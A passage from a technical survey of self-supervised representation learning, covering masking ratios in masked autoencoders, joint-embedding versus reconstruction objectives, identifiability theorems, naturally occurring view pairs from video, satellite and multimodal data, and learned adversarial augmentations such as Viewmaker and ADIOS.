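| One patch hidden | Texture of its part | 0.80 × average of the other patches in its part + 0.14 × average of the other parts |
| Two whole parts hidden | Identity | 0.62 × average of the visible patches |
| All but one patch hidden | Texture of the visible patch's part | 0.67 × visible patch within the same part, 0.33 × visible patch elsewhere |

When one patch is hidden, its neighbours provide most of the available information about it, so identity adds little. Without noise, the neighbours would get all the weight. When two whole parts are hidden, none of their patches are visible, so only identity connects the two views. When only one patch is visible, the hidden patches include others from the same part, so texture connects the views again. The encoder also cannot separate the contributions of identity and the individual part to the visible value.

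Patch size matters separately from the mask ratio. If the mask hid two patches in every part instead of two whole parts, it would still hide half the image, but the four textures, rather than identity, would link the visible and hidden patches. Random masking with small patches tends to have this effect.

Kong and colleagues conclude that very small and very large masks both favour low-level factors. They tested this by training masked autoencoders on ImageNet at five mask ratios and measuring how far the models classify by shape rather than texture (shape bias) and how well a network built on the encoder locates objects in photographs (the detection score).

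| Mask ratio | Object recognition, linear classifier (%) | Shape bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.5 | 0.135 | 30.5 |
| 25% | 53.6 | 0.255 | 32.4 |
| 50% | 60.1 | 0.246 | 34.9 |
| 75% | 67.4 | 0.256 | 39.7 |
| 90% | 63.0 | 0.201 | 37.2 |

All three measures are lower at a mask ratio of 90% than at 75%, as the theory predicts. Between 25% and 75%, however, recognition improved by almost 14 points while shape bias hardly changed, so accuracy can improve without a shift from texture to shape. In a separate series at a mask ratio of 75%, recognition rose from 62.6% to 69.0% to 73.3% as patch size grew from 8 to 16 to 32 pixels. Kong and colleagues describe a drop at 32 pixels, but their published figures show a rise.

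Zhang and colleagues also expect a middle masking ratio to work best, but for a different reason. Hiding more of each image makes the visible parts of same-class images more alike, which creates useful implicit pairs, but hiding too much also makes different classes look alike. On CIFAR-10, same-class images were closest, relative to images of different classes, at a ratio of about 70%. The lower shape bias at 90% fits Kong and colleagues' explanation more directly, though both effects could occur together.

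### Predicting representations instead of pixels

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the representation of the hidden part of an input instead of its pixels. Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024) study a version called self-distillation in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*. In this version, an online encoder learns to predict the output of a target encoder, sometimes through a small predictor network.

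A JEPA learns its target, which changes what the loss penalizes. If the hidden part of a photograph contains grass, a masked autoencoder is penalized for every error in the position of a blade, but a JEPA can leave the blades out of the target representation and avoid that penalty. It could also leave out everything, which is called collapse, so these models need some safeguard to prevent this.

That does not fully explain why pixel prediction keeps detail, because no encoder can help reconstruct detail that is completely unpredictable. The difference arises when detail is partly predictable and has a large effect on pixels. For networks made only of linear layers, Littwin and colleagues attribute JEPA's avoidance of noisy features to an implicit bias of training. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) solved linear versions of both approaches exactly.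 Their joint-embedding model aligns two views while keeping its outputs uncorrelated and equally spread.

Let each factor correspond to a separate direction in the data, with variance $s$ across images, and let the view scheme perturb it with variance $a$. If the encoder has too few outputs for all the factors, the solutions of Van Assel and colleagues imply that it keeps those with the highest values of

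$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s+a}} \ \text{ for reconstruction}, \qquad \frac{s}{s+a} \ \text{ for joint embedding}.$$

The joint-embedding score depends only on how large the perturbation is relative to the factor's variance. The reconstruction score also rises with the factor's variance, because a factor that changes many pixels contributes more to the squared error.

For example, suppose an encoder has one output, which can represent either shape, with variance 1, or an irrelevant background factor. The view scheme perturbs shape with variance 0.1. The table gives the level of background perturbation above which the encoder represents shape.

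| Variance of the background factor | Reconstruction | Joint embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none needed | 0.05 |
| 100 | 10,900 | 10 |

Reconstruction does better than joint embedding until the background has as much variance as shape, because it keeps shape without relying on the view scheme. Beyond that point joint embedding does better, and when the background is strong, reconstruction needs a perturbation more than a thousand times as large. Van Assel and colleagues also prove that more data cannot make up for a view scheme that perturbs the irrelevant factors too little, although it does solve this problem for networks trained with labels.

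Their experiments with deep networks are consistent with this. They corrupted photographs with pixelation, noise or blur and measured how much recognition accuracy fell between the mildest and the most severe corruption. On average, it fell by 25.1% for a masked autoencoder, 12.4% for BYOL and 10.5% for DINO, another self-distillation method. However, BYOL and DINO normally use crops and colour distortion, so the methods differ in both view scheme and prediction target.

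### What the recent theorems recover

*LeJEPA* (2025), by Balestriero and LeCun, describes designing the prediction task as fairly natural, because designers can use their knowledge of the data to create views that share the desired information. It is more critical of existing safeguards against collapse, and replaces them with a penalty that pushes the representations towards a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction.

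Klindt and colleagues proved in 2026 what this loss can recover, and Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, restate the theorem. The latent vector $z$ has $d$ independent Gaussian factors with variance 1, and its partner, such as the next state in a sequence, is

$$\tilde{z} = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh noise of the same kind and $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. Write $h(z)$ for the representation as a function of the latent vector. If $h(z)$ is also a standard Gaussian vector in $d$ dimensions, then

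$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(\tilde{z}) - h(z)\rVert^2 \ge 2(1-\rho)d,$$

and only rotations and reflections of $z$ reach the minimum. Curved functions of $z$ align less well. If $\rho = 0.9$, the values of a factor in the two views have a correlation of 0.9, but their squares have a correlation of only 0.81.

Every factor changes in every pair here, so there is no content in the strict sense, yet the encoder recovers all the factors. Zimmermann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for InfoNCE. Both results assume that all factors are equally stable, and in both the recovered factors remain mixed together.

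Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, allow more complicated dynamics. In latent distribution matching, training fits the joint distribution of the representations to an assumed model, and InfoNCE-type methods, BYOL and JEPAs correspond to different choices of that model and of how to estimate entropy. Their theorem allows a nonlinear predictor but requires that:

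- prediction errors are Gaussian, in the world as well as in the model, and no direction is free of error;
- the encoder is invertible on the data;
- the predictor's outputs cover the latent space.

An optimal encoder then recovers the latent vector up to an affine map, which is a linear map plus a shift. In a simulation of a moving dot, a linear readout recovered the dot's position with $R^2 = 0.94$. Recovery was only approximate with the cruder entropy estimate that corresponds to common JEPAs.

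Mikulasch and Zenke question the idea that self-supervised learning works by discarding detail. They note that representations often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, while image data is typically estimated to have a few tens. They argue that training mostly rearranges the information so that abstract features are easier to read. This need not contradict Van Assel and colleagues, whose encoders must discard something because they have fewer outputs than there are factors.

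*SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restores strict content by adding a second kind of pair. The predictive pairs follow the Gaussian model above and recover the whole latent vector up to a rotation or reflection. The invariant pairs hold one block of factors fixed while the other block changes. If the outputs assigned to the fixed block also depend on the changing factors through a matrix $A$, a change $\Delta$ in those factors moves these outputs by $A\Delta$. Requiring these outputs to agree within each invariant pair forces $A$ to be zero, provided the pairs together change the factors in every direction. Because the overall map is a rotation or reflection, the other outputs then contain none of the fixed factors either.

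Hua and colleagues also bound the leakage when agreement is imperfect. If the mean squared disagreement is at most $\varepsilon$ and every direction of the changing block has a mean squared change of at least $\mu$, the size of $A$ is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\mu}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\mu = 0.25$, the bound is 0.2.

DSReg, the method of Zheng and colleagues, separates individual factors by using the set of observed variables that each factor can affect. The distribution alone is not enough to find the right axes, because rotating a Gaussian vector leaves its distribution unchanged. If position affects one set of variables and colour another, any mixture of the two affects both sets, so DSReg searches for the rotation in which the factors affect as few observed variables as possible. This identifies each factor up to order and sign, as long as no two factors affect exactly the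 same set and their effects do not cancel.

The condition on sets is weak for many kinds of data, but it seems to fail for the raw pixels of the running example. Because the object can appear anywhere, its shape, position and hue can each affect every pixel, so all three factors have the same set.

| Result | Main assumptions | What stays mixed |
|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA (Klindt and colleagues' theorem) | Gaussian factors that all change at the same rate; Gaussian representation | All factors, by a rotation or reflection |
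| Latent distribution matching | Gaussian prediction errors; invertible encoder; predictor covers the latent space | All factors, by an affine map |
| SplitJEPA | LeJEPA's model; known block sizes; invariant pairs that vary in every direction | Factors within each block |
| DSReg | LeJEPA's model; a different set of affected variables for each factor; no cancellation | Nothing except order and sign |

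### Reruns of one masking scheme and comparisons between schemes

These theorems are about recovering the true factors. Nelson and colleagues make weaker assumptions about the data and prove statistical identifiability for internal representations, including those of masked autoencoders. Their theorem assumes that a model's final outputs are the same in every optimal run. Masked autoencoders meet this condition because squared error has a single best prediction, the average described above.

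Suppose two runs have encoders $g$ and $g'$ and decoders $d$ and $d'$. Since $d(g(x)) = d'(g'(x))$, one can translate the first representation into the second by applying $d$ and then undoing $d'$. If each decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most $1 + L$, the translation does so by at most $(1+L)^2$, or $1 + 2L + L^2$. When $L$ is small, the translation almost preserves distances, so it is close to a rigid transformation, made up of rotations, reflections and shifts. The theorem bounds the remaining gap by

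$$\epsilon = c_D\,\Delta\,\sqrt{2L + L^2},$$

where $c_D$ and $\Delta$ do not depend on the model. The square root is 0.46 for $L = 0.1$ and 0.14 for $L = 0.01$, so the bound tightens slowly as decoders distort distances less.

Nelson and colleagues tested this on small autoencoders for handwritten digits, where they could control the distortion. Runs agreed more closely when the distortion was lower. The constant $L$ is hard to measure in large models, but the small rigid gaps they found between masked autoencoders, including one pair of different sizes, are encouraging.

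None of this shows that encoders trained with different masking schemes agree. Statistical identifiability covers only reruns of one training recipe, and a new mask distribution changes the loss. The one exception, in principle, is two schemes that use the same masks at different frequencies. The best prediction for a mask doesn't depend on how often it occurs, so both schemes have the same ideal outputs, and the argument carries over if both networks reach them. But masked autoencoders normally hide a fixed number of patches, so a 50% scheme and a 75% scheme never leave the same set of patches visible, and the theorem doesn't establish whether their encoders agree.

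Under Kong and colleagues' account, a model trained with one patch hidden in the four-part example should need all four textures, because the hidden patch could be in any part, while a model trained with two whole parts hidden should need only identity. If both recovered these factors exactly, one could estimate identity from the textures with $R^2 = 0.8$, but each texture from identity with only $R^2 = 0.5$. Anyone comparing two masked autoencoders with different masks should therefore fit translations in both directions, because a single symmetric score would not show this difference.

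## Using pairs that the world supplies

Designers write the rules for crops, colour distortion and masks. A learner can also train on pairs that nobody edited, such as two frames of a video, a speech recording and the movements that produced it, or two satellite images of one field. The loss works the same way wherever the pairs come from. Mikulasch and Zenke count augmentations, temporal neighbours and masked context as views of the same data. When pairs occur naturally, the factors that stay fixed might depend entirely on how the pairs arise, and not on any choice by the designer.

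### Nearby moments in time

Consecutive video frames usually show the same objects in slightly different places. Slow feature analysis (Wiskott and Sejnowski, 2002) learns outputs that change as little as possible between frames without being constant. It measures change by squared distance, as the alignment term does. Rotating a representation leaves squared distances the same, so this measure of slowness cannot separate one factor from another.

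Before the LeJEPA theorem, Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, found a way to separate them. They assume that most changes between frames are tiny and a few are large, which they call sparse change. In their model, the factors are independent and the next values follow

$$p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}) \propto \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_i |z_{t,i} - z_{t-1,i}|^{\alpha}\Big).$$

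With $\alpha = 2$ the changes are Gaussian, and smaller values of $\alpha$ make them sparser. The theorem requires $\alpha$ below 2, Gaussian starting values, and a generator that produces a different image for each setting of the factors. A model with the correct $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ that reproduces the distribution of image pairs then recovers every factor, up to order and sign.

An example shows why sparseness matters. Suppose an object moves one unit to the right. If the two outputs are horizontal and vertical position, they change by $(1, 0)$. If the outputs are rotated by 45 degrees, they change by about $(0.71, 0.71)$. With $\alpha = 2$, the sum in the formula is 1 in both cases. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it is 1 for the aligned outputs and 1.68 for the rotated ones. The rotated model therefore assigns too low a probability to purely horizontal moves and cannot match the data.

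Klindt and colleagues checked the assumption on over 300,000 transitions of object outlines, taken from YouTube videos and street scenes. They measured changes in each outline's area and in its horizontal and vertical position. The best-fitting $\alpha$ was between 0.44 and 0.69 in every case, so these changes are very sparse. But the factors were not independent, because an object's motion typically changes both its position and its apparent size. Artificially removing such dependencies from one dataset did not clearly improve recovery.

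They then trained a variational autoencoder on outlines of pedestrians, using $\alpha = 1$ for simplicity. The score below is the average correlation between each factor and its best-matching output, multiplied by 100. For the Gaussian version, the table gives the best of six settings.

| Mean gap between frames | Sparse-change model | Gaussian version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 66.1 | 63.1 |
| 0.15 s | 79.6 | 78.2 |

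On the real outlines, the sparse-change model's lead over the best Gaussian setting was smaller than the variation between training runs. On drawn shapes with sparse changes built in, it had a much larger lead (69.8 against 52.0). The video measurements are stronger evidence for the sparse-change assumption than these scores are for the method.

### How the time gap selects factors

The gap between frames mattered more than the assumed shape of the changes. Klindt and colleagues found that recovery improved as the gap grew and then levelled off, and they suggest that longer gaps give the model more varied pairs to learn from. Their model is also trained to reconstruct each frame, which encourages it to keep position and size even when they change. A contrastive learner doesn't reconstruct frames, so a longer gap can make it lose factors.

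Suppose a fixed camera films objects passing through a room. The correlation between a factor's values at two moments falls as $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the time between them and $T$ is the factor's persistence time. In this example, $T$ is 5 seconds for an object's position and 10 minutes for the shape of the object in view, and the background never changes.

| Gap | Position | Shape | Background |
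|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 minute | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1 hour | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Only the background is strictly content. In practice, with frames a tenth of a second apart, a learner with enough outputs would treat position as nearly fixed. With frames a minute apart, position would no longer help it match them, but shape, which here stands for the object's identity, still would. With frames an hour apart, the learner could match them only by recognising the room, which is probably the factor the designer cares about least.

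Two contrastive learners trained on this video, one with a gap of a tenth of a second between paired frames and the other with a gap of a minute, should therefore share shape and background but not position, even if they use the same data, loss and edits.

### Two modalities

Pairs can also come from different kinds of measurement, or modalities, such as images and text. In *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, each modality has private factors as well as its own renderer:

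$$x_1 = f_1(c, s, m_1), \qquad x_2 = f_2(c, \tilde{s}, m_2).$$

Here $m_1$ affects only the first modality and $m_2$ only the second. The theorem assumes the usual conditions on content and style, and that the private factors are independent of everything else. The optimal encoders then depend on content alone. An encoder that responded to $m_1$ would produce mismatches, because the other modality contains no information about $m_1$. The gap that Cai and colleagues found applies to the claim that the encoders also retain all the content.

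To remove a factor with augmentations, a designer has to find an edit that changes it. Pairing two modalities also removes private factors, which only one of the modalities records. In an example from Karakasis and Saad, motion sensors track a speaker's tongue, lips and jaw while a microphone records the sound. Both recordings depend on the phoneme and on the speaker's identity and speaking rate. Only the microphone picks up the acoustics of the room, so a learner that matches the two recordings should ignore the room.

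Simulations with two modalities matched the theorem. The representation predicted content with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95 and private factors with an $R^2$ of 0.00, regardless of the dependence between content and style. However, the private factors were independent by construction. In ordinary photographs, content can predict private factors, as when a teapot makes a kitchen background more likely.

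### The caption writer as designer

The same work tested the theory on rendered images with generated captions. Each caption named the object's kind and its position, such as top left, so these two factors were content. Captions also named the object's colour, but the name came from a palette chosen at random from three, so the same hue could get different names, which made colour a style factor. The captions never mentioned the object's rotation, the spotlight's position or the background colour, so these factors were private to the image.

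The encoders needed at least three or four outputs to recover the kind of object and its position well. They mostly discarded the factors private to the image, however many outputs they had. With spare outputs, they also kept some information about colour. Contrary to the theorem, the text representation predicted with 48–80% accuracy which of five types of phrasing a caption used, although phrasing was private to the text. This is probably because phrasing is discrete and the theorem covers only continuous factors.

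In the running example, captions such as "a teapot on the left" fix shape and rough position, as colour distortion does. Captions such as "a red teapot" fix shape and hue, as cropping does. Two image encoders trained on the same pictures could differ as the colour learner and the crop learner do, only because two people described the pictures differently. The match with augmentation is not exact, because "left" covers a range of positions and the precise position within that range is private to the image.

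Real caption writers are less consistent and may mention colour only when it seems noteworthy, so the image and caption share colour in only some pairs. The experiments suggest that an encoder with many outputs will keep such partly shared factors, and that reducing the number of outputs favours the factors that every pair shares. When comparing two image-text models, it therefore helps to know what the captions mention and how many outputs the encoders have.

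### Repeated records of a place or a patient

Satellites photograph the same places repeatedly. Mañas, Lacoste and colleagues (2021) used this in *Seasonal Contrast* to collect about a million images of roughly 200,000 places, with five images of each place about three months apart so that pairs would differ in season. They point out that no artificial edit can show what a snowy summit looks like after the snow melts.

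They compared three ways of training a small image network on this collection. The first was MoCo-v2 with ordinary edits, which treats images of one place on different dates as negatives. The second used these images as positive pairs and applied the same kinds of edits. The third, their own method, gave the encoder three output spaces, following the leave-one-out approach of Xiao and colleagues. One space is invariant to both seasons and edits, another only to seasons, and the third only to edits.

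| Training | Land cover, EuroSAT (accuracy, %) | Land cover, BigEarthNet (average precision, %) | Detecting change (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits only | 83.7 | 70.8 | 40.7 |
| Edits and seasonal pairs | 89.5 | 73.6 | 40.1 |
| Three output spaces | 93.1 | 77.0 | 46.9 |

Seasonal pairs helped to classify land cover, which is mostly the same in every season, but did not help to detect change. Mañas and colleagues had expected the second result, because a representation that ignores time should be poor at detecting changes over time. But F1 fell by only 0.6 points, on ten validation images. F1 combines the share of real changes that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The detector also used the encoder's internal layers, which may keep information that the trained output discards. The gain from the third method is stronger evidence that time-dependent information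 is useful for detecting change.

Later work also finds that the value of such pairs depends on the task. *A Genealogy of Foundation Models in Remote Sensing* (2025) warns that they may not suit projecting how a forest recovers from fire, because that task needs seasonal differences. In *Rank-based Geographical Regularization*, Burgert, Hackel and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption that temporal pairs help in general and found that their effect varies between tasks and is sometimes negative.

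The augmentations applied to natural pairs also matter. When Burgert and colleagues added greyscale conversion of a fifth of the views to a pipeline of crops, flips and quarter turns, average accuracy over six classification tasks fell by 3.8 points. They explain that differences between spectral bands help distinguish types of vegetation. Copying the SimCLR pipeline would remove this information even if every pair were natural.

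Medical recordings can be paired across people or across time. Karakasis and Saad describe several people who lie in a brain scanner and press a button whenever a checkerboard appears. If the views are recordings of different people, they share the response to the task, while each person's spontaneous brain activity is private. Two scans of one patient on different days would instead share the patient's anatomy and any lasting illness. A learner trained on pairs of different people should discard much of what makes patients different, while a learner trained on pairs from the same patient should keep it.

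The response to a task can be much weaker than the spontaneous activity around it. As in Van Assel and colleagues' comparison, a model that reconstructs single recordings would favour the stronger spontaneous activity, while a model that matches recordings from different people would favour the response they share.

### When the theorem's conditions become hypotheses

Someone who designs an augmentation can usually check what it changes. When the world supplies the pairs, nobody has chosen which factors stay fixed, so the conditions of the block-identifiability theorem become hypotheses about the data that researchers must defend for each dataset.

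| Condition | A way it can fail |
|---|---|
| Content is exactly equal in both views | A builder covers a field between two satellite passes, or a caption names the wrong object |
| Every style factor sometimes changes | The camera never moves, so the background stays fixed in every pair |
| The data cover all combinations of factors | Snow never falls on some of the crops |
| Private factors are independent | Two scanners of the same make add the same distortion |

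A failure in the second or fourth row can make a learner keep a factor unrelated to the phenomenon of interest. For example, the learner would match scans by the scanner's distortion as readily as by the patient's anatomy.

Karakasis and Saad also point out that when two learned functions of two views are closely correlated, the functions may have created the correlation themselves, especially if they are flexible. Showing that the views share something real requires an assumed model of how the data arose and conditions under which the method recovers the common factor instead of an artifact. Testing the functions on new pairs can expose agreement that came from overfitting, but not a distortion that both scanners add to every recording.

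### What the world fixes and what people choose

With natural pairs, the designer no longer makes some of the decisions. The designer doesn't choose how long objects last or how fast they move, and the sparse changes that Klindt and colleagues measured are properties of the videos. In the fixed-camera example, a learner would keep shape whether the gap was a tenth of a second or a minute, so designers who chose different gaps within that range would still produce learners that share shape.

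Even when pairs occur naturally, people choose the window, the sensor and the sample. Klindt and colleagues kept only pairs in which the same object appeared in both frames, so identity was constant partly because of their selection. Mañas and colleagues sampled places around cities and left out cloudy images. When they trained their method on 100,000 images, average precision on BigEarthNet was 75.5% with places near cities and 72.6% with places spread evenly over the continents. Burgert and colleagues train their model to represent nearby places similarly, but only within a radius they set.

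When pairs come from one video, the world determines how long each factor persists, and the designer chooses the time gap within each pair. If every factor's correlation fades steadily with time, any factor that survives a long gap also survives a short one. The factors available to the long-gap learner are then a subset of those available to the short-gap learner, whereas the colour learner and the crop learner each keep a factor that the other discards. Anyone who argues that models converge because they learn what co-occurs in the world therefore also has to specify the time window.

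Factors that change in cycles don't fit the ranking. Satellite images taken six months apart differ in season, while images taken a year apart share it and differ mainly in slower changes, such as new buildings. A learner trained on yearly pairs could keep information about the season, while training on six-month pairs would favor discarding it.

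## Choosing or learning views to obtain chosen factors

Designers often know which factors they want a learner to represent and have to find views that lead it to do so. The block-identifiability theorem suggests using views that hold those factors fixed and vary everything else. Both conditions matter because an encoder that can match views by an easy factor may neglect a harder one.

Tian and colleagues showed this with videos of handwritten digits moving across background photographs. The first view was a series of past frames, and the second was a single image that shared only chosen factors with a later frame. They then tested how well simple readouts could recover each factor from the representation. Digit and background each have ten classes, so guessing gives an error of 90% on either.

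| Factors the views share | Digit error (%) | Background error (%) | Position error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8 | 88.6 | 13.6 |
| Position | 57.9 | 87.6 | 4.0 |
| Background | 88.6 | 51.7 | 16.1 |
| Digit and position | 14.5 | 88.9 | 13.7 |
| All three | 88.8 | 56.3 | 16.2 |

When the views shared the digit, its position and the background, the encoder learned little except the background. A designer had to make the background differ between views for the encoder to learn the digit. Also keeping the position the same across views did not help much, because the encoder still favoured the digit.

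### Views for any target representation

*A Theoretical Characterization of Optimal Data Augmentations in Self-Supervised Learning* (Feigin, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) derives augmentations that make a new learner reproduce a target representation, such as a trained network's outputs for a set of images. The paper treats two representations as equivalent if an invertible linear map plus a shift turns one into the other.

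Their theorems cover kernel models, which pass an input $x$ through a fixed feature map $\phi$ and learn only a linear map on top, $f(x) = \Theta\phi(x)$. They assume that:

- no output of the target is redundant, given the others;
- the feature map makes the training examples linearly independent, as a Gaussian kernel does for any distinct examples;
- among the encoders with the lowest loss, training finds the one with the smallest weights.

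The view scheme then needs only one edit, a projection $P$ in the feature space that keeps the directions the target depends on and deletes the rest. It applies $P$ to an example half the time and otherwise leaves the example unchanged. To align the two kinds of view, an encoder must satisfy $\Theta P\phi(x) = \Theta\phi(x)$, so it cannot use the deleted directions. The part of the loss that prevents collapse makes it use all the others.

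As a simplified example, suppose the feature map outputs shape, position and hue as three numbers. If the target is shape and position, $P$ sets hue to zero. If the target is the sum of shape and hue, $P$ sets position to zero and replaces shape and hue with their average. An object with shape 3 and hue 1 then gets the value 2 for both, which preserves their sum but removes their difference. A designer can therefore obtain a mixture that has no everyday name as easily as they can obtain a familiar factor.

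The same edit works for the spectral contrastive loss, a theoretical stand-in for SimCLR's loss, and for VICReg, which prevents collapse by keeping outputs varied and uncorrelated. Barlow Twins needs a different edit. Feigin and colleagues tested VICReg on three image collections, with a ResNet-50 or a vision transformer as the target. After the best rotation, the average distance from the target was between 0.14 and 0.7, compared with 120 for a random baseline. The tests applied the edits in feature space, not to pixels.

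An edited feature vector may not correspond to any real image, so the edit has to be approximated in pixels. Feigin and colleagues' approximated images looked unlike the originals, and different kernels needed visibly different edits to reach the same target. For ordinary neural networks, they show that the target representation still achieves the lowest possible loss, but other representations might also achieve that loss.

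In theory, a designer can choose augmentations that produce almost any representation, so the data alone do not lead every learner to the same one. In practice, the method requires the target's outputs in advance, and the edits depend on the architecture. The theorems also do not establish whether commonly used augmentations lead to very different representations.

### Separating individual factors

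Even when views hold exactly the wanted factors fixed, the encoder can still mix those factors with one another under the block-identifiability theorem. *Variance Fingerprints*, published in October 2026, gives designers a way to separate them. Each factor fluctuates between views around an average that is fixed for each image, and the designer records how strongly it fluctuates. Because the factors vary between views, they are style by the strict definition, and their averages serve as content instead.

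The designer draws a list of augmentation strengths $s_i$ once for each image $i$. The variance of factor $\alpha_j$ across that image's views follows

$$\log \operatorname{Var}(\alpha_j \mid i) = b_{0j} + b_j \cdot s_i.$$

The slopes $b_j$ are the factor's variance fingerprint, which describes how its fluctuations respond to the strengths.

For example, suppose one strength $s$ controls the variances of horizontal and vertical position, which are $e^s$ and $e^{2s}$. An encoder could output the two positions or, equally well for most purposes, their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The covariance of these two mixtures is $(e^s - e^{2s})/2$, which is 0 for an image with $s = 0$ but about $-2.3$ for one with $s = 1$. A learner that requires its outputs to fluctuate independently for every image can therefore rule out the mixtures. If the two positions had equal fingerprints,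 the covariance would be 0 for every image, and the learner could not distinguish the mixtures from the positions.

The theorem requires that:

- the renderer is smooth and produces a different image for each setting of the factors;
- the factors fluctuate independently around each image's averages, with Gaussian distributions;
- the averages vary in every direction, the strengths fill a continuous region, and every combination of averages and strengths can occur;
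- given any recorded information about style, style varies independently of content, and it covers the same range whatever that information is.

If all the fingerprints differ, any two models that fit the data recover the same factors up to order, scale and a shift. Factors with the same fingerprint can mix. One strength can separate many factors, and one factor may even be unaffected by the strengths.

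The accompanying learner has to identify which image a view came from. It compares the view with a stored average for each image and gives less weight to differences that the recorded strengths make likely. A second loss encourages the variances of its outputs to follow the formula.

The main image experiment used dSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes, with edits to horizontal position, vertical position and size. The learner received no information about which edit affected which output. In the table, alignment is the average correlation between each factor and its best-matching output. The other score measures how well the whole representation predicts the factors.

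| Variation in strength between images | Alignment of single outputs | $R^2$ from the whole representation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.837 | 0.881 |
| 0.2 | 0.928 | 0.877 |
| 0.5 | 0.932 | 0.848 |
| 1 | 0.579 | 0.394 |

Moderate variation separated the factors better, and the representation kept most of its information about them. The scores for separation and retained information both collapsed at the highest setting, but the average squared shift was about 7.4 times as large at that setting, so the cause is unclear. The experiments did not include natural photographs, for which a designer would rarely have an edit that targets each factor. Where such edits exist, researchers could compare two learners output by output instead of only as blocks.

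### Training a generator against the encoder

Some researchers let an algorithm choose the views. Tian and colleagues based their method on what they call the InfoMin principle, under which good views share only the information that a task needs. For an image $x$ and a task with label $y$, the two best views each contain as much information about the label as the whole image does, but otherwise have as little in common as possible. Writing $I$ for mutual information and $v$ and $v'$ for the views, the goal is

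$$\min_{v,\,v'} I(v; v') \quad \text{with} \quad I(x; y) = I(v; y) = I(v'; y).$$

The generator uses a reversible transformation to convert each pixel's colour into a new colour space. One of the three new channels becomes the first view, and the other two become the second. Training alternates between updating two encoders to raise the InfoNCE estimate of the information the views share and updating the generator to lower it. New encoders then learn from the finished views.

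Without labels, the generator's training does not enforce the constraint on $y$. Tian and colleagues found that the generator usually removed too much shared information, and that runs with the same settings varied considerably. They then added classifiers that predicted the label from each view during the generator's training.

| Views used for contrastive learning | Accuracy on STL-10, from red-green-blue (%) | From brightness and colour channels (%) |
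|---|---|---|
| Original channels | 81.5 ± 0.2 | 86.6 ± 0.2 |
| Generator without labels | 82.4 ± 3.2 | 84.3 ± 0.5 |
| Generator with some labels | 86.0 ± 0.6 | 87.0 ± 0.3 |

*GIMM* (2023) raises a similar concern about learned views of graphs: adversarial training removes redundant information but may leave too little useful information.

Tamkin, Wu and Goodman (2020), in *Viewmaker Networks*, let the generator alter the input more freely but limit the total change. Their objective is

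$$\max_V \min_g \mathcal{L}\big(g(x + \delta_1),\, g(x + \delta_2)\big),$$

where $g$ is the encoder, $\mathcal{L}$ is the contrastive loss, and the generator $V$ produces the perturbations $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. One round of training works as follows:

1. Give $V$ the image twice, with different random noise, to obtain two perturbations.
2. Rescale each perturbation to a fixed total size, called the distortion budget.
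3. Add the perturbations to the image and clip pixel values to the valid range.
4. Update the encoder to lower the loss and, in alternating steps, the generator to raise it.

On CIFAR-10, encoders trained with these views recognised objects with 84.5% accuracy, compared with 86.2% for SimCLR's hand-designed edits. Random noise of the same total size gave 52.0%, so the higher accuracy depended on the learned structure of the perturbations.

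Shi, Siddharth and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Masking for Self-Supervised Learning*, learn masks through the same kind of contest. In their method, ADIOS, a masking network proposes several masks for each image. The encoder learns to represent the masked and unmasked views alike, while the masking network learns to make this harder. The learned masks tend to cover whole objects or regions, so the encoder can rely less on neighbouring pixels than it can with random masks, which usually leave part of each object visible.

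The benefit of learned masks depends heavily on the method they are added to. ADIOS, which learns its masks, raised BYOL's accuracy from 56.3% to 61.4% on a reduced-resolution set of 100 ImageNet classes, but raised SimCLR's only from 55.1% to 55.9%. At full resolution, a version that needs less compute raised BYOL's accuracy from 74.3% to 80.8% and lowered SimCLR's from 77.5% to 76.1%.

### When the generator destroys a useful factor

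Training a generator to raise the loss pushes it to disrupt whatever the encoder uses to match views. If the encoder relies on a digit in the image, the easiest way to raise the loss may be to overwrite the digit. If this happened in every view, training would not encourage the encoder to represent digits, even if someone later wanted to recognise them.

In *Feature Dropout*, Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) tested how often such destruction happens and how it affects the encoder. They placed shapes, digits or letters on CIFAR-10 photographs and trained encoders with either Viewmaker or SimCLR's augmentations. Viewmaker learned to add strokes to digits, draw squares around shapes and cover letters with letter-like marks, but only in some views. When they perturbed images 1,200 times, the overlaid symbol was usually either still easy to recognise or almost impossible to.

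| Symbol on the photograph | Photographed object, Viewmaker (%) | Photographed object, SimCLR edits (%) | Symbol, Viewmaker (%) | Symbol, SimCLR edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 79.8 | 76.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Digit | 69.3 | 58.8 | 94.3 | 86.7 |
| Letter | 71.9 | 74.8 | 96.9 | 94.1 |

Viewmaker often destroyed the digits, yet its encoder recognised both the digits and the photographed objects better than the encoder trained with edits that left the digits readable. Tamkin and colleagues attribute this to feature dropout, in which an easy feature is sometimes missing, so the encoder has to learn others as well. This counteracts feature suppression. They found a similar pattern in recordings of spoken digits over background noise, where Viewmaker's encoder did best on both speech and noise.

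They also proved a version of this for a linear contrastive model in which each feature has some correlation between views. Adding noise to one feature lowers its correlation, and the next training step improves the other features more, on average, than it would have without the noise. The proof assumes that the noisy feature is already partly learned, the other feature is not yet learned well, and the weights are small. It covers only a single step, but simulations of longer training showed the same benefit.

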